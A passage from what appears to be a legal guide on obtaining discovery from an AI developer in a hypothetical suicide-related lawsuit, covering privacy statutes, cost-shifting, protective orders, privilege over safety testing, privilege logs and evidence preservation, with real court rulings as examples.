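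The developer can also demand those chats from the family. Colorado Lawyer describes *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), in which a federal court held that the Act blocks subpoenas to providers but does not excuse a party from obtaining its own messages. Because the city could request its messages from its pager company, it had to do so.

The consent exception will seldom help with strangers' accounts, because most conversations about suicide are not public. The California Supreme Court has applied the exception to posts that users set to public (Justia, *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*), and a chat that someone published through a public link might qualify.

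The family could instead ask for records that are not contents, which the Act generally lets a provider disclose to private parties. For example, it could ask how many accounts the software flagged for self-harm each month and how many of those a person reviewed. These totals don't reveal anyone's messages. Individual flags are harder to classify, because the Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and a label reading "self-harm, 94 percent" arguably fits that definition. If the family still needs the conversations themselves, it could propose a random sample of 300 with names removed, read only by a clinical expert and two lawyers. That would answer an ordinary privacy objection, but it can't override the Act if the Act applies.

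### Burden

Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a developer does not have to search electronic sources that it identifies as not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost. Even if the developer proves that burden or cost, the judge can order the search when the family shows good cause, and can set conditions, including terms on who pays.

The rule suits old backup tapes and damaged systems, so an experiment tracker that engineers use every day should not qualify. The size of the data can still make production burdensome. According to Debevoise, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case, ordered Meta to produce datasets it had used for fine-tuning (later training on selected examples) but found that requiring the raw or original data would be unduly burdensome.

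A sworn cost estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported the publishers' accusation that OpenAI hid its search tools. The family should therefore ask whoever signs the estimate to list the existing search tools and say whether the figure assumes using them.

#### A worked example

Suppose the agent that ran Harbor kept logs, and the developer moved them into 400 compressed archives that also hold every other team's logs. The archives are dated but have no index. An engineer swears that restoring one archive takes three hours at $150 an hour plus $50 of computing, or $500 in total.

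| What the developer restores | Archives | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | $200,000 |
| February 1 to June 10, 2025 | 60 | $30,000 |
| A random sample from those dates | 10 | $5,000 |
| The other archives from those dates | 50 | $25,000 |

Limiting the dates saves $170,000. The sample then helps show whether the remaining archives are worth opening. If four of the ten contain Harbor logs, the best estimate is that 24 of the 60 do, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from about 9 to 42. If none of the ten contains them, as many as 14 of the 60 still could, so that result would weaken the family's request but would not prove that the logs are gone.

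Judges have handled real disputes this way. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a discrimination suit in New York, the judge had the employer restore five backup tapes before deciding who should pay for the rest. She then charged the employee a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching the remaining tapes, and had the employer pay for its own lawyers' review. On the same terms, the family would owe $6,250 for the last 50 archives.

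The family could pay more in California. A state statute makes the requesting party pay the reasonable expense of translating data into usable form when necessary, and in *Toshiba America Electronic Components v. Superior Court* (2004) the Court of Appeal applied it to backup tapes. If a judge treated the compressed archives the same way, the family might owe the whole $30,000. It should get the estimate before making the request.

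### Security

AI developers also object that disclosure would be dangerous. Safety testing records can contain instructions for making a weapon or attacking a computer system, because testers check whether the model will give them. In Harbor's case, a failed conversation may describe a method of suicide, and the scripts may show other people how to get past the model's safeguards.

No discovery rule specifically addresses the security objection, so the developer must show good cause under Rule 26(c) to get a protective order. It should have to identify the dangerous passages. A general statement that "safety evaluations are sensitive" would cover all 8,400 Harbor conversations, even though most might contain nothing a stranger could misuse.

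A developer can also object that producing the files would put their security at risk. *OpenAI Must Hand Over GPT-4 Dataset In Authors' IP Fight* (Atkins, 2025) reports that this argument failed to stop production in *Tremblay*. Still, a law firm's network is probably less secure than a leading developer's, so the family can reasonably agree to encryption, a log of who opens each file and a duty to report a breach. It should also agree to keep the files out of public AI tools. Colorado Lawyer notes that the Delaware Court of Chancery has warned that putting confidential discovery material into an open tool counts as disclosing it to a third party.

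Redaction works for public filings but can ruin the evidence for expert review. If Model X told a simulated user how many pills to take, an expert who sees a black box in place of those words cannot tell whether the reply was dangerous or harmless. It is better for the expert to read the full text under restrictions, and for public filings to replace the details with a description such as "[names a drug and a dose]." The production can omit weapons material unrelated to the user's death.

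### Production is not publication

A protective order can address many of these objections by barring the family from making the records public. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper that was party to a lawsuit from publishing what it had learned through discovery. Without such an order, a party can generally share what it receives, so the developer will want one in place before it produces anything.

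Most protective orders are agreements that the judge signs. They let each side mark its own documents confidential, and nobody checks the markings unless the other side challenges them. Developers may mark nearly everything. The family should insist on a short deadline for the developer to defend a marking once challenged, and might propose terms like these:

> The requester's lawyers and two named experts may read the full Harbor conversations on an encrypted computer. The user's parents may read every record about account [number]. Public filings will describe, but not repeat, instructions for self-harm. Plaintiffs in other suits over Model X may receive these files if they agree in writing to follow this order.

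#### When the records reach the court file

The public can usually read a document once the family attaches it to a court filing. Marking it confidential is not enough to prevent this, so whoever wants secrecy must persuade the judge to seal it. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that sealing requires compelling reasons when the filing is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case. For most discovery motions, good cause is enough. The Harbor conversations could therefore stay sealed when the family attaches them to a motion to compel, then become public when it uses them to oppose summary judgment.

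California's rules of court require a judge who seals a record to find an overriding interest that outweighs public access, and to seal no more than necessary. Those rules do not apply to records filed with discovery motions.

District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley applied the federal test to chatbot conversations on December 3, 2026. The case arose from killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in February. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Northern District of California. The defendants wanted Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs to stay secret.

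The judge refused, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the defendants had not "met their burden" of giving specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access. She wrote that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. She ordered the release of the logs on December 8, with narrow redactions.

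OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and a continuing police investigation. The police had not asked for sealing, and British Columbia opposed it. The judge called the reference to the province's privacy law "vague" and noted that nobody there had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more the motions had been pending.

The plaintiffs requested the redactions. The judge let them withhold "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those conversations under seal. She did not let them redact possible sexual content involving a minor. A central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including how it responded to prompts for violent sexualized fantasies.

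A developer could distinguish this ruling if the family wanted to publish other users' chats. Van Rootselaar was dead, the claims were about her own conversations, and much of the material was already public. Strangers who told Model X that they were suicidal have a far stronger claim to secrecy, and their words may matter less to the case. The ruling helps the family more with the conversations in its relative's account, but the same test could put the relative's most private messages in the public file, which the family may regret. The family should decide early which passages it would ask a judge to seal, and write down a specific reason for each.

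#### Use in other lawsuits

Other families may want the same records. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favored giving people in related lawsuits access to material a party has already produced, so that they don't have to repeat the discovery. Someone who wants the Harbor files would ask the first court to modify its protective order. That judge decides whether the files are relevant enough to the second case to justify the change, and the judge in the second case decides whether the plaintiff there may obtain them.

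A sharing clause in the original order avoids most of this work. The developer will resist it, and may offer a better settlement if the family drops the clause and destroys every copy of the records when the case ends. If the family accepts, the next plaintiffs will have to make their own requests, and by then the developer may have deleted some of the originals under its ordinary retention schedule.

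## Testing claims of legal privilege over safety work

A judge who orders production of a trade secret can limit who reads it, but a valid claim of privilege usually lets the developer keep a document from everyone on the family's side, including the lawyers. The family should therefore check each claim carefully. Safety work at AI companies often passes through the legal department, and an email isn't privileged just because it has a lawyer's name on it.

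### What the law protects

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that Model X failed 40 Harbor conversations, the developer may be able to withhold the email. The engineer must still answer when the family's lawyer asks how many conversations failed, and the developer must still produce the scores.

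Federal Rule 26(b)(3) protects work product, meaning documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. The family can overcome this protection for factual material by showing that it has a substantial need and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions and theories get much stronger protection. California protects a lawyer's written impressions absolutely but allows discovery of other work product if withholding it would unfairly prejudice the party seeking it.

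In federal court, state law governs privilege when it supplies the claim, as it does for wrongful death and defective design, under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. ACEDS's *Understanding the Dominant Purpose Test for Determining Whether Privilege Applies* describes a federal magistrate judge applying California privilege law in passengers' sexual assault suits against Uber. A family bringing a state-law claim in federal court in San Francisco should expect California privilege law to apply too, although the federal rule on work product would still apply.

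### Documents with two purposes

Many safety documents have both a legal and an engineering purpose. For claims under federal law, the leading decision in California is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022). A company and its law firm had withheld documents that mixed legal advice with tax help. The court held that such a document is privileged only if its primary purpose was to get or give legal advice.

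The company wanted the broader test that courts use for work product. That test covers a document if someone created it because of expected litigation and would not have created it in substantially similar form otherwise. The court refused, partly because a broader privilege would encourage companies "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision."

The Ninth Circuit left open whether to adopt the looser test from *Kellogg Brown & Root*, a 2014 D.C. Circuit case about a company's internal investigation. Under that test, legal advice need only be one of a document's significant purposes. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in that reasoning but thought it would change the result only in close cases. The Supreme Court took up the tax dispute, then dismissed it in 2023 without a decision. According to JD Supra, the justices seemed worried at oral argument that companies would abuse the looser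 test.

In California, attorney-client privilege depends on the dominant purpose of the relationship between the lawyer and the client. It does not apply if a company hires a lawyer mainly for business advice. In *Costco v. Super. Ct* (2009), a lawyer had interviewed two warehouse managers and written Costco a 22-page letter about overtime law. The trial court ordered Costco to produce the factual parts. The Supreme Court of California reversed, holding that the whole letter was privileged because Costco had hired the lawyer for legal advice. The employees suing Costco could still look for the same facts elsewhere.

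A recent dispute over Meta's research is closer to AI safety testing. Several states said that Meta's in-house lawyers had pushed a researcher, Jason Sattizahn, to change his findings, and Meta tried to block his testimony about it. In August 2026, Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to ban that testimony entirely. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice. She protected one exhibit consisting entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

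She also gave an example that the family could use. Suppose a lawyer tells a researcher to change report A, and the company then publishes a revised version, A1. The lawyer's message may be privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what was in A. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that a magistrate judge in the same litigation had taken a similar approach in May, protecting lawyers' messages about changing a slide deck but ordering Meta to produce the original deck. The family should therefore request every version of the nine-page Harbor summary, because comparing them could show what was removed.

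Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied the federal test and noted that California's is different. A state judge in Los Angeles had restricted the same researcher's testimony in a similar case.

### Applying the tests to safety records

#### A release evaluation

The developer's engineers ran Harbor to decide whether Model X was ready for release, and they would have run it even if the company had no lawyers. The conversations and scores are therefore not privileged under either test, and they are not work product because nobody ran Harbor for a lawsuit. A separate email in which a lawyer assessed the legal risk of releasing the model with those scores probably is privileged.

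The launch reviews in record B may need redactions. If researchers, policy staff and a lawyer commented on the same document, the developer can black out the lawyer's legal advice and produce the rest. A lawyer's comment that users might find the new tone insincere is product advice, so the developer should produce that too.

#### Adversarial testing directed by counsel

Suppose another family threatened to sue in August 2025, and the developer's outside lawyers hired testers to measure how easily Model X gave dangerous replies. The test results are probably work product. The prompts may get the stronger protection given to lawyers' opinions, because they could reveal what the lawyers thought the other side would try to prove.

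The developer would cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, although OpenAI was the party seeking production in that case. The plaintiffs were authors whose complaint included ChatGPT's summaries of their books, and OpenAI wanted all their test prompts, including those whose results had not supported their claims. In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Illman ordered production, treating the prompts as factual material and holding that the authors had waived protection by using some of the results in their complaint. A later decision that year overruled the order.

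District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín concluded in August that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had written them in ways that reflected their views about how to question ChatGPT. She limited production to the material behind the results in the complaint.

Her ruling offers good support for withholding tests that lawyers designed for a case, but little for withholding Harbor, which engineers wrote months before anyone threatened to sue. If the developer's lawyers merely added "at the direction of counsel" to a test that engineers already ran every month, the family should ask for the earlier runs and compare them.

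The family's right to test the model could weaken its claim to the lawyers' test results, because a judge may find no substantial need for them if the family's own expert can run similar conversations on the saved version. If the developer has since deleted that version, the old results may be the only evidence of how it behaved, and the family has a much better argument for obtaining the factual parts.

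#### A review after an incident

Record C includes the notes a reviewer made when the software flagged the account. Reviewing flagged accounts is routine work, so those notes are not privileged. An investigation after the user's death is harder to classify. The family also needs a separate request for it, because their request for record C only covers the period until the developer learned of the death.

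The nearest precedents are data breach cases. Capital One already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant when a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. After the breach, Capital One's law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, but the report would go to the lawyers. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, and the district judge affirmed. Capital One expected lawsuits, but it would have commissioned a very similar report without them. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

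Experian won a similar dispute in a California federal court in 2017. Its outside lawyers had hired Mandiant to help them give legal advice, and the company's own incident response team did not receive the full report.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also took a more protective view in *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025). It protected investigations that lawyers carried out for an electricity company after a bribery scandal, even though the company also used the results for business decisions. Mondaq's *The Attorney-Client Privilege Post-2025 Federal Rules Amendments* treats the case as a guide to keeping such investigations confidential. The decision does not bind courts in California, but the developer will probably cite it alongside *Kellogg*.

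The family should ask who commissioned the investigation, whose budget paid for it, who received the report, and whether company policy requires a written review after every death linked to the product. If it requires one and engineers used the report to change Model X, the case looks like Capital One's. If outside lawyers ran a separate inquiry while the safety team wrote its own report, the family will probably get only the safety team's report.

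Staff may also have used a chatbot to analyze the incident. EDRM's *Privilege* discusses *U.S. v. Heppner*, in which a judge held that documents a defendant had generated with AI were neither privileged nor work product, partly because no lawyer had directed him to create them. An engineer who asked a chatbot about the company's legal exposure without a lawyer's instructions may have created a document the developer must produce.

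### Privilege logs

The family cannot challenge a claim of privilege over a document it doesn't know about. Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires a party that withholds documents as privileged to describe them. Parties usually do this in a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. California's section 2031.240 calls for a log where necessary.

The December 2025 amendments to the federal rules, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted, now require the parties' discovery plan to give their views on when and how to claim privilege. The judge may put those terms in the scheduling order. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the rules still do not require a privilege log as such. Berman's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026) emphasizes that the parties can negotiate a flexible format.

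The family could accept a single log entry for all emails with trial lawyers after the complaint, but insist on separate entries for record C and anything about Harbor. It should also ask for a privilege log within 30 days of each production. According to *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026), plaintiffs in the social media litigation complained that Meta had removed 73,841 documents from its logs and produced them months after fact discovery closed. By then, the plaintiffs needed the judge's permission to question most witnesses about them.

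#### An entry for record C

Suppose the user died on October 9, 2025, and the developer's log contains this:

> October 2, 2025. Memo regarding account. Legal department. Attorney-client privilege and work product.

The family can't tell who wrote the memo, who read it or why. A proper entry might read:

> Entry 31. Account review memo, four pages, October 2, 2025. Author: [name], trust-and-safety manager. Recipients: [name], in-house lawyer; [name], head of safety operations. Nobody else received it. The author asked for legal advice on whether the company could contact the police about the user. The developer withholds pages 1 and 2 under attorney-client privilege. It has produced pages 3 and 4, which describe the account's history, and both attachments (the flag history and the reviewer's notes).

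This entry shows that a manager was considering calling the police a week before the death, which is strong evidence that the company knew about the danger. It does not reveal the question's wording or the lawyer's answer, but the family can depose the manager about what she had read and what she did next.

The entry also drops the work-product claim, which requires the developer to have expected litigation on October 2. If the developer keeps that claim, the family can argue that the developer's duty to preserve evidence began by that date.

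#### Defects that justify a motion

A missing page count is not worth a judge's time. These defects usually are:

| Defect | What to ask the judge to order |
|---|---|
| The entry names no lawyer | The document, or an explanation of whose legal advice it contains |
| The stated purpose is only "legal review" | A sworn statement from the person who requested the review |
| A lawyer was one of many recipients | Everyone's name and job, and the parts that did not seek legal advice |
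| The developer withheld the attachments with the email | A separate entry for each attachment, or production |
| The developer claims work product for a routine review | Facts showing when and why it expected a lawsuit |
| One entry covers hundreds of documents from before the suit | Separate entries |

Courts usually respond to an inadequate privilege log by ordering a better one. In California, *Catalina Island Yacht Club v. Superior Court* (Aronson, 2015) held that a trial judge cannot treat the privilege as waived because a log is inadequate. Even a party that serves no log keeps its privilege if it objected on time, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast December 4, 2015* (2015). A federal judge in the Ninth Circuit has more freedom to find a waiver, after considering how late or uninformative the log is and how much harm that caused.

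The family should also avoid combining a good complaint about a privilege log with weak requests. In a 2025 case, the Santa Barbara Superior Court ordered the University of California to serve a better log, but denied most of the motion and made the party that filed it pay $4,770 in sanctions.

### Private review by the judge

If the log and sworn statements do not settle the dispute, a federal judge can read the documents privately (in camera review). In the Uber cases, *PTO No. 14* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) required the company to prove that documents it had produced by mistake were privileged and to make them available to the judge. The family should pick a few important documents for review, since a judge is unlikely to read thousands.

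California law is stricter. Under section 915 of its Evidence Code, a judge cannot decide whether attorney-client privilege protects a communication by ordering a party to reveal it. That was the second reason the Supreme Court of California reversed in *Costco*. The judge can still ask about the circumstances, such as whether the lawyer was acting as a lawyer and whether the communication was confidential. The judge can also privately review most kinds of work product, but only after deciding that attorney-client privilege does not apply.

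The facts around a document therefore matter more in superior court. Before filing the motion, the family should depose the trust-and-safety manager about why she wrote the October 2 memo.

### Waiver and OpenAI's deleted datasets

A party can lose privilege by disclosing the legal advice or by relying on it in court. Judge Stein's reversal of the waiver ruling against OpenAI shows that either can be hard to prove.

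According to *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018, and the company used them to make two datasets for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024, its lawyers told the authors suing it that the datasets were deleted because of "non-use." In January 2025, an in-house lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from answering further questions about it. That June, the company tried to withdraw its earlier letters and remove the reference to non-use. It later wrote that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

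Judge Wang found a waiver on three grounds. OpenAI had disclosed a reason it also called privileged, made its claims a "moving target," and put its good faith at issue by denying willful infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) quotes her offer to let OpenAI avoid the good-faith waiver by giving up its good-faith defense and any factual arguments against willfulness.

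Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that Judge Stein called OpenAI's shifting position "not a good look" at a January 2026 hearing. But in his February 6 order, he reasoned that OpenAI had not disclosed anything privileged, because "non-use" is a fact about the datasets and reveals no legal advice. He found OpenAI's later wording "inartful" but not serious enough to waive privilege. He also held that denying willfulness is different from claiming a good-faith belief that the conduct was legal, a claim OpenAI had promised not to make.

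The ruling left the lawyers' communications privileged as the case moved to summary judgment, but it also requires witnesses to give any business reason that isn't privileged, which helps the family. Stein called it improper for OpenAI's lawyer to stop the witness from answering a question about nonprivileged facts behind the deletion. The family can therefore ask why the developer turned off a safety filter, even if lawyers discussed that choice.

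The developer does not waive privilege just by denying negligence. It probably would if its chief executive testified that the company released Model X because its lawyers had approved the safety tests. The family should respond to any such testimony by immediately asking the developer to produce the lawyers' advice.

### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege does not protect communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the OpenAI case, Judge Wang read a sample of the documents and declined to apply this exception because the conversations about deletion came after the alleged piracy, so they could not have furthered it. Judge Stein agreed on that point.

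Meta lost on the same exception in Washington, D.C. It had produced four documents to the District's attorney general, then demanded them back as privileged. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Williams), decided in October 2025, the judge read them privately. Meta's researchers had written that, because of investigations and lawsuits, lawyers advised them to remove, block or limit research on harm to teenagers. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had used legal advice to obscure its liability. She ordered it to produce the documents within seven days.

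Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The judge refused to reconsider in January 2026, and in July the District's highest court declined to step in. That court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so it did not fully endorse her decision.

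The family should not expect the same result in California. The D.C. judge applied the exception to "misconduct" as well as crime and fraud, but California's statute covers only crime and fraud. In federal civil cases under federal privilege law, the Ninth Circuit requires proof that the exception more likely than not applies, a higher standard than probable cause. The magistrate judge who ordered Meta to produce the original slide deck refused to apply the exception to the lawyers' messages about the deck.

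Telling engineers to write accurately and avoid speculation is ordinary legal advice. But a lawyer who tells them to delete the failing Harbor conversations before a regulator asks for them may be helping to conceal evidence, and the family would have a serious argument that the crime-fraud exception to privilege applies.

### The order to recheck Meta's claims

A party that finds a few bad privilege claims can ask the judge to make the other side review more of its claims. During the states' trial against Meta in August 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said a Meta in-house lawyer was "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege, according to Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. The states then asked for a review of every claim, arguing that it seemed "logically impossible" for Meta to have described the wrong standard in only one document, Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege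 Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* reported.

The states settled for up to $17.1 billion two days after making that request, but people with personal injury claims continued the dispute. They asked instead for a special master, a neutral person the court appoints, to check Meta's privilege claims. In September a federal judge in California ordered Meta to recheck 300 documents itself. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv," short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

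The court did not find that all 300 claims were wrong, and a company that rechecks its own claims may repeat its mistakes. As a fairer method, the family could propose that a neutral lawyer review a random sample of 50 entries and that the developer recheck the rest at its own expense if more than five are wrong. Before agreeing, the family should make sure the sample includes documents about Harbor and the account review, since hundreds of ordinary contract emails would reveal little about either.

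### Does disclosure discourage candid testing?

Companies argue that employees will stop writing honestly about risks if plaintiffs can read their work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Meta in the D.C. appeal, arguing in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* that the ruling threatened to bring "routine attorney advice" within the crime-fraud exception. Companies that want to obey the law need frank advice, and a lawyer who fears disclosure may not put a warning in writing.

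Some companies have asked for a separate "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect candid internal reviews even if no lawyer took part. The idea comes from a 1970 decision that protected a hospital's reviews of patient care. Most courts have since refused to extend it to ordinary safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews done before an accident. The court reasoned that companies have good reasons to look for dangers anyway, including avoiding lawsuits. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Court of Appeal rejected the privilege because only the state legislature can create new privileges.

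The reasoning in *Dowling* applies well to release evaluations. A developer needs to test a chatbot before selling it, and a company that skips an obvious test gives the family an argument that it was negligent. The worry about candor is more persuasive for reviews after a death, when engineers know their words may be used against the company. They might write less, or discuss the cause only by phone. But a broad privilege would let a company hide the only clear account of why its safeguards failed.

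A 2005 federal law protects certain reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations, but not the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect engineers' candid analysis of an incident while leaving the account logs, test conversations and scores open to discovery.

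## When records are destroyed or an order is disobeyed

An order to produce the Harbor conversations won't help the family if the developer has already deleted them. In federal court, Rule 37(e) covers electronic evidence that a party should have kept but lost, and Rule 37(b) covers a party that disobeys a discovery order. The family has to prepare for both well before either happens, first by putting the developer on notice and later by getting orders clear enough to enforce.

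### When the duty to preserve begins

A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Judges developed this duty in their decisions, and Rule 37(e) relies on it without adding to it. Under the committee note reproduced by EDRM, the judge considers how much notice the company had that a suit was likely and that the information would be relevant, and tries not to judge with hindsight.

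In the hypothetical, the user died on October 9, 2025. The family could argue for any of four dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Did the duty begin? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Another family threatens to sue over Model X | Probably, for evidence of how Model X treats users at risk |
| October 2 | A manager asks a lawyer about calling the police | Doubtful, unless the developer claims it already expected a lawsuit |
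| Mid-October | The developer learns of the death and finds the flags on the account | Probably |
| November 3 | The family's lawyers write to the developer | Yes |

The developer may reply that it owed the August duty only to the other family. This argument has some support, because under the committee note, a party's duty to keep records for another case does not necessarily mean it had a duty in this one. But both families would need the same tests and model versions, and a company that has received one such threat can expect more.

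### The preservation letter

A preservation letter asks the other side to stop deleting evidence. It does not create the duty, but it makes it very hard for the developer to say later that it did not expect a suit or did not know which records mattered. The family's lawyers won't have heard of Harbor yet, so the letter has to describe records by what they are for:

> We represent the family of [name], who used account [number] and died on October 9. We expect to sue over Model X. Please suspend all deletion of the items below, and tell your outside testers and reviewers to do the same.
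>
> 1. every saved version of Model X since March 1, 2025, including rejected and intermediate versions, with the system prompts, safety filters and software needed to run them
> 2. the prompts, full outputs, scores and grading instructions from tests of self-harm, flattery or agreeableness
> 3. experiment trackers, code history and the logs of any AI agents that ran those tests
> 4. chat channels and direct messages about the tests, the training or this account, including disappearing messages and messages on personal phones
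> 5. the account's conversations, saved memory, flags and reviewers' notes, and the records of any investigation of the death
>
> Please confirm by November 10 what you have suspended, and identify any of these items that you have already deleted.

The last sentence may be the most useful. If the developer answers it, the family learns what is missing while a backup may still exist. Otherwise, the family has a good reason to ask a judge for a preservation order.

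The developer may say that keeping old model versions costs too much. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, which costs $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Versions saved during training can be several times larger, and a developer may have hundreds of them. The family could therefore agree to a shorter list once it knows which versions came just before and after each change.

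Outside firms generally have no duty to keep evidence for someone else's lawsuit until they receive a subpoena. A letter to the firm that reviewed the account is still worth sending, but an instruction from the developer that hired it will probably be more effective. The family also has a duty to keep evidence, so the developer can ask for sanctions if a relative wipes the user's phone to give it to a sibling.

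### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The broadest preservation order against an AI developer so far came in the New York copyright litigation. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise ..." until she ruled otherwise.

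OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The court's order required it to keep them for users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and for most business customers who connected their software to its models. The order did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose agreements said OpenAI would store none of their data. OpenAI objected that complying would require substantial and expensive engineering work and break its privacy promises to people outside the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in June.

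The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, and Judge Wang approved their agreement in October. The duty had ended on September 26, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had saved by then and to continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers identified.

The privacy objection was a good one, since someone who deletes a conversation about an illness can reasonably expect the company to delete it too. But it would have little force against this family's request for one dead relative's account, a set of simulated conversations and a few versions of a model, because none of these would require the developer to keep a stranger's chats. A judge who thought the 2025 order went too far could still grant the family's request.

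### What Rule 37(e) requires

Under Rule 37(e), a judge who hears that electronic evidence is missing works through these questions:

1. Should the party have kept the information because it was in litigation or expected to be?
2. Did the party lose it because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or replace it through more discovery?
4. If the answers are all yes, did the loss harm the other side? The judge may then order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice."
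5. Did the party intend to keep the other side from using the information in the lawsuit? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

Suppose the developer's engineers saved a version of Model X on May 20, 2025, just before the training change in record B. The developer's software deletes intermediate versions after 180 days, so it deletes this one on November 16, which is 13 days after the family's letter.

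The duty clearly existed by then. To show that it took reasonable steps, the developer can point out that the deletion was routine. A judge may take that into account, but under the committee note a company that expects a lawsuit may have to interrupt its routine. Under the note, the judge should also consider a party's resources and experience of litigation, and neither would help a large developer that could have kept the file for very little money.

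Replacing the version would be difficult. A copy might survive on a backup or on the server where engineers tested it. If not, the developer could repeat the training from an older version, but that could be expensive, and the result would not be identical because training is partly random.

The developer might instead offer the old Harbor results for the deleted version. Suppose engineers ran 600 conversations on that version and 600 on its successor, and found three dangerous replies in the first set and six in the second. The rate doubled, but the family's expert would need thousands of conversations with each version to rule out chance. The expert can no longer run them on the deleted version, so its loss did harm the family's case.

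A judge could let the family tell the jury when and how the developer deleted the version, and could bar the developer's expert from testifying that the older version was just as dangerous. She could not use the fourth step to exclude all of the developer's evidence on its central defense, or to tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the developer. The committee reserved those measures for intentional loss because evidence that a company loses through carelessness might have helped the company.

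The result depends heavily on dates and motives:

| What happened to the May 20 version | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Software deleted it on July 19, under a 60-day policy | Nothing under Rule 37(e), because the duty had not begun |
| Software deleted it on November 16, but a backup survives | The developer restores the backup, and the judge goes no further |
| Software deleted it on November 16 because the lawyers never told the engineers about the letter | Measures to cure the harm |
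| A manager read the letter and ordered an early deletion on November 5 | The severest measures become available |

A harder case falls between the last two rows. The lawyers might have told the engineers about the letter, and the engineers might have known what the software was about to do and let it run. Companies rarely write down a wish to destroy evidence, so the family would have to prove intent from circumstances, such as whether the same engineers saved other versions that week. The judge can decide intent herself or leave it to the jury. Even if intent is proven, she does not have to impose any of the severe measures, and the committee advised against them when the lost information was relatively unimportant.

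### OpenAI's accusations against xAI

Messages that delete themselves are even harder to deal with, because the other side may never learn that they existed. In its motion of February 2, 2026 in the Texas antitrust case, OpenAI accused X and xAI of using such messages to destroy evidence. The motion is only one side's account, but it shows how a party can try to prove that messages it has never seen were lost.

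The main evidence was a sworn declaration from a former finance chief of xAI, who worked there from April to July 2025. As quoted by OpenAI (2026), he called disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company." He said he discussed business with Elon Musk only over Signal and XChat, two messaging services, and that Musk set those messages to disappear within a week, with more sensitive ones disappearing sooner. He did not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in another case.

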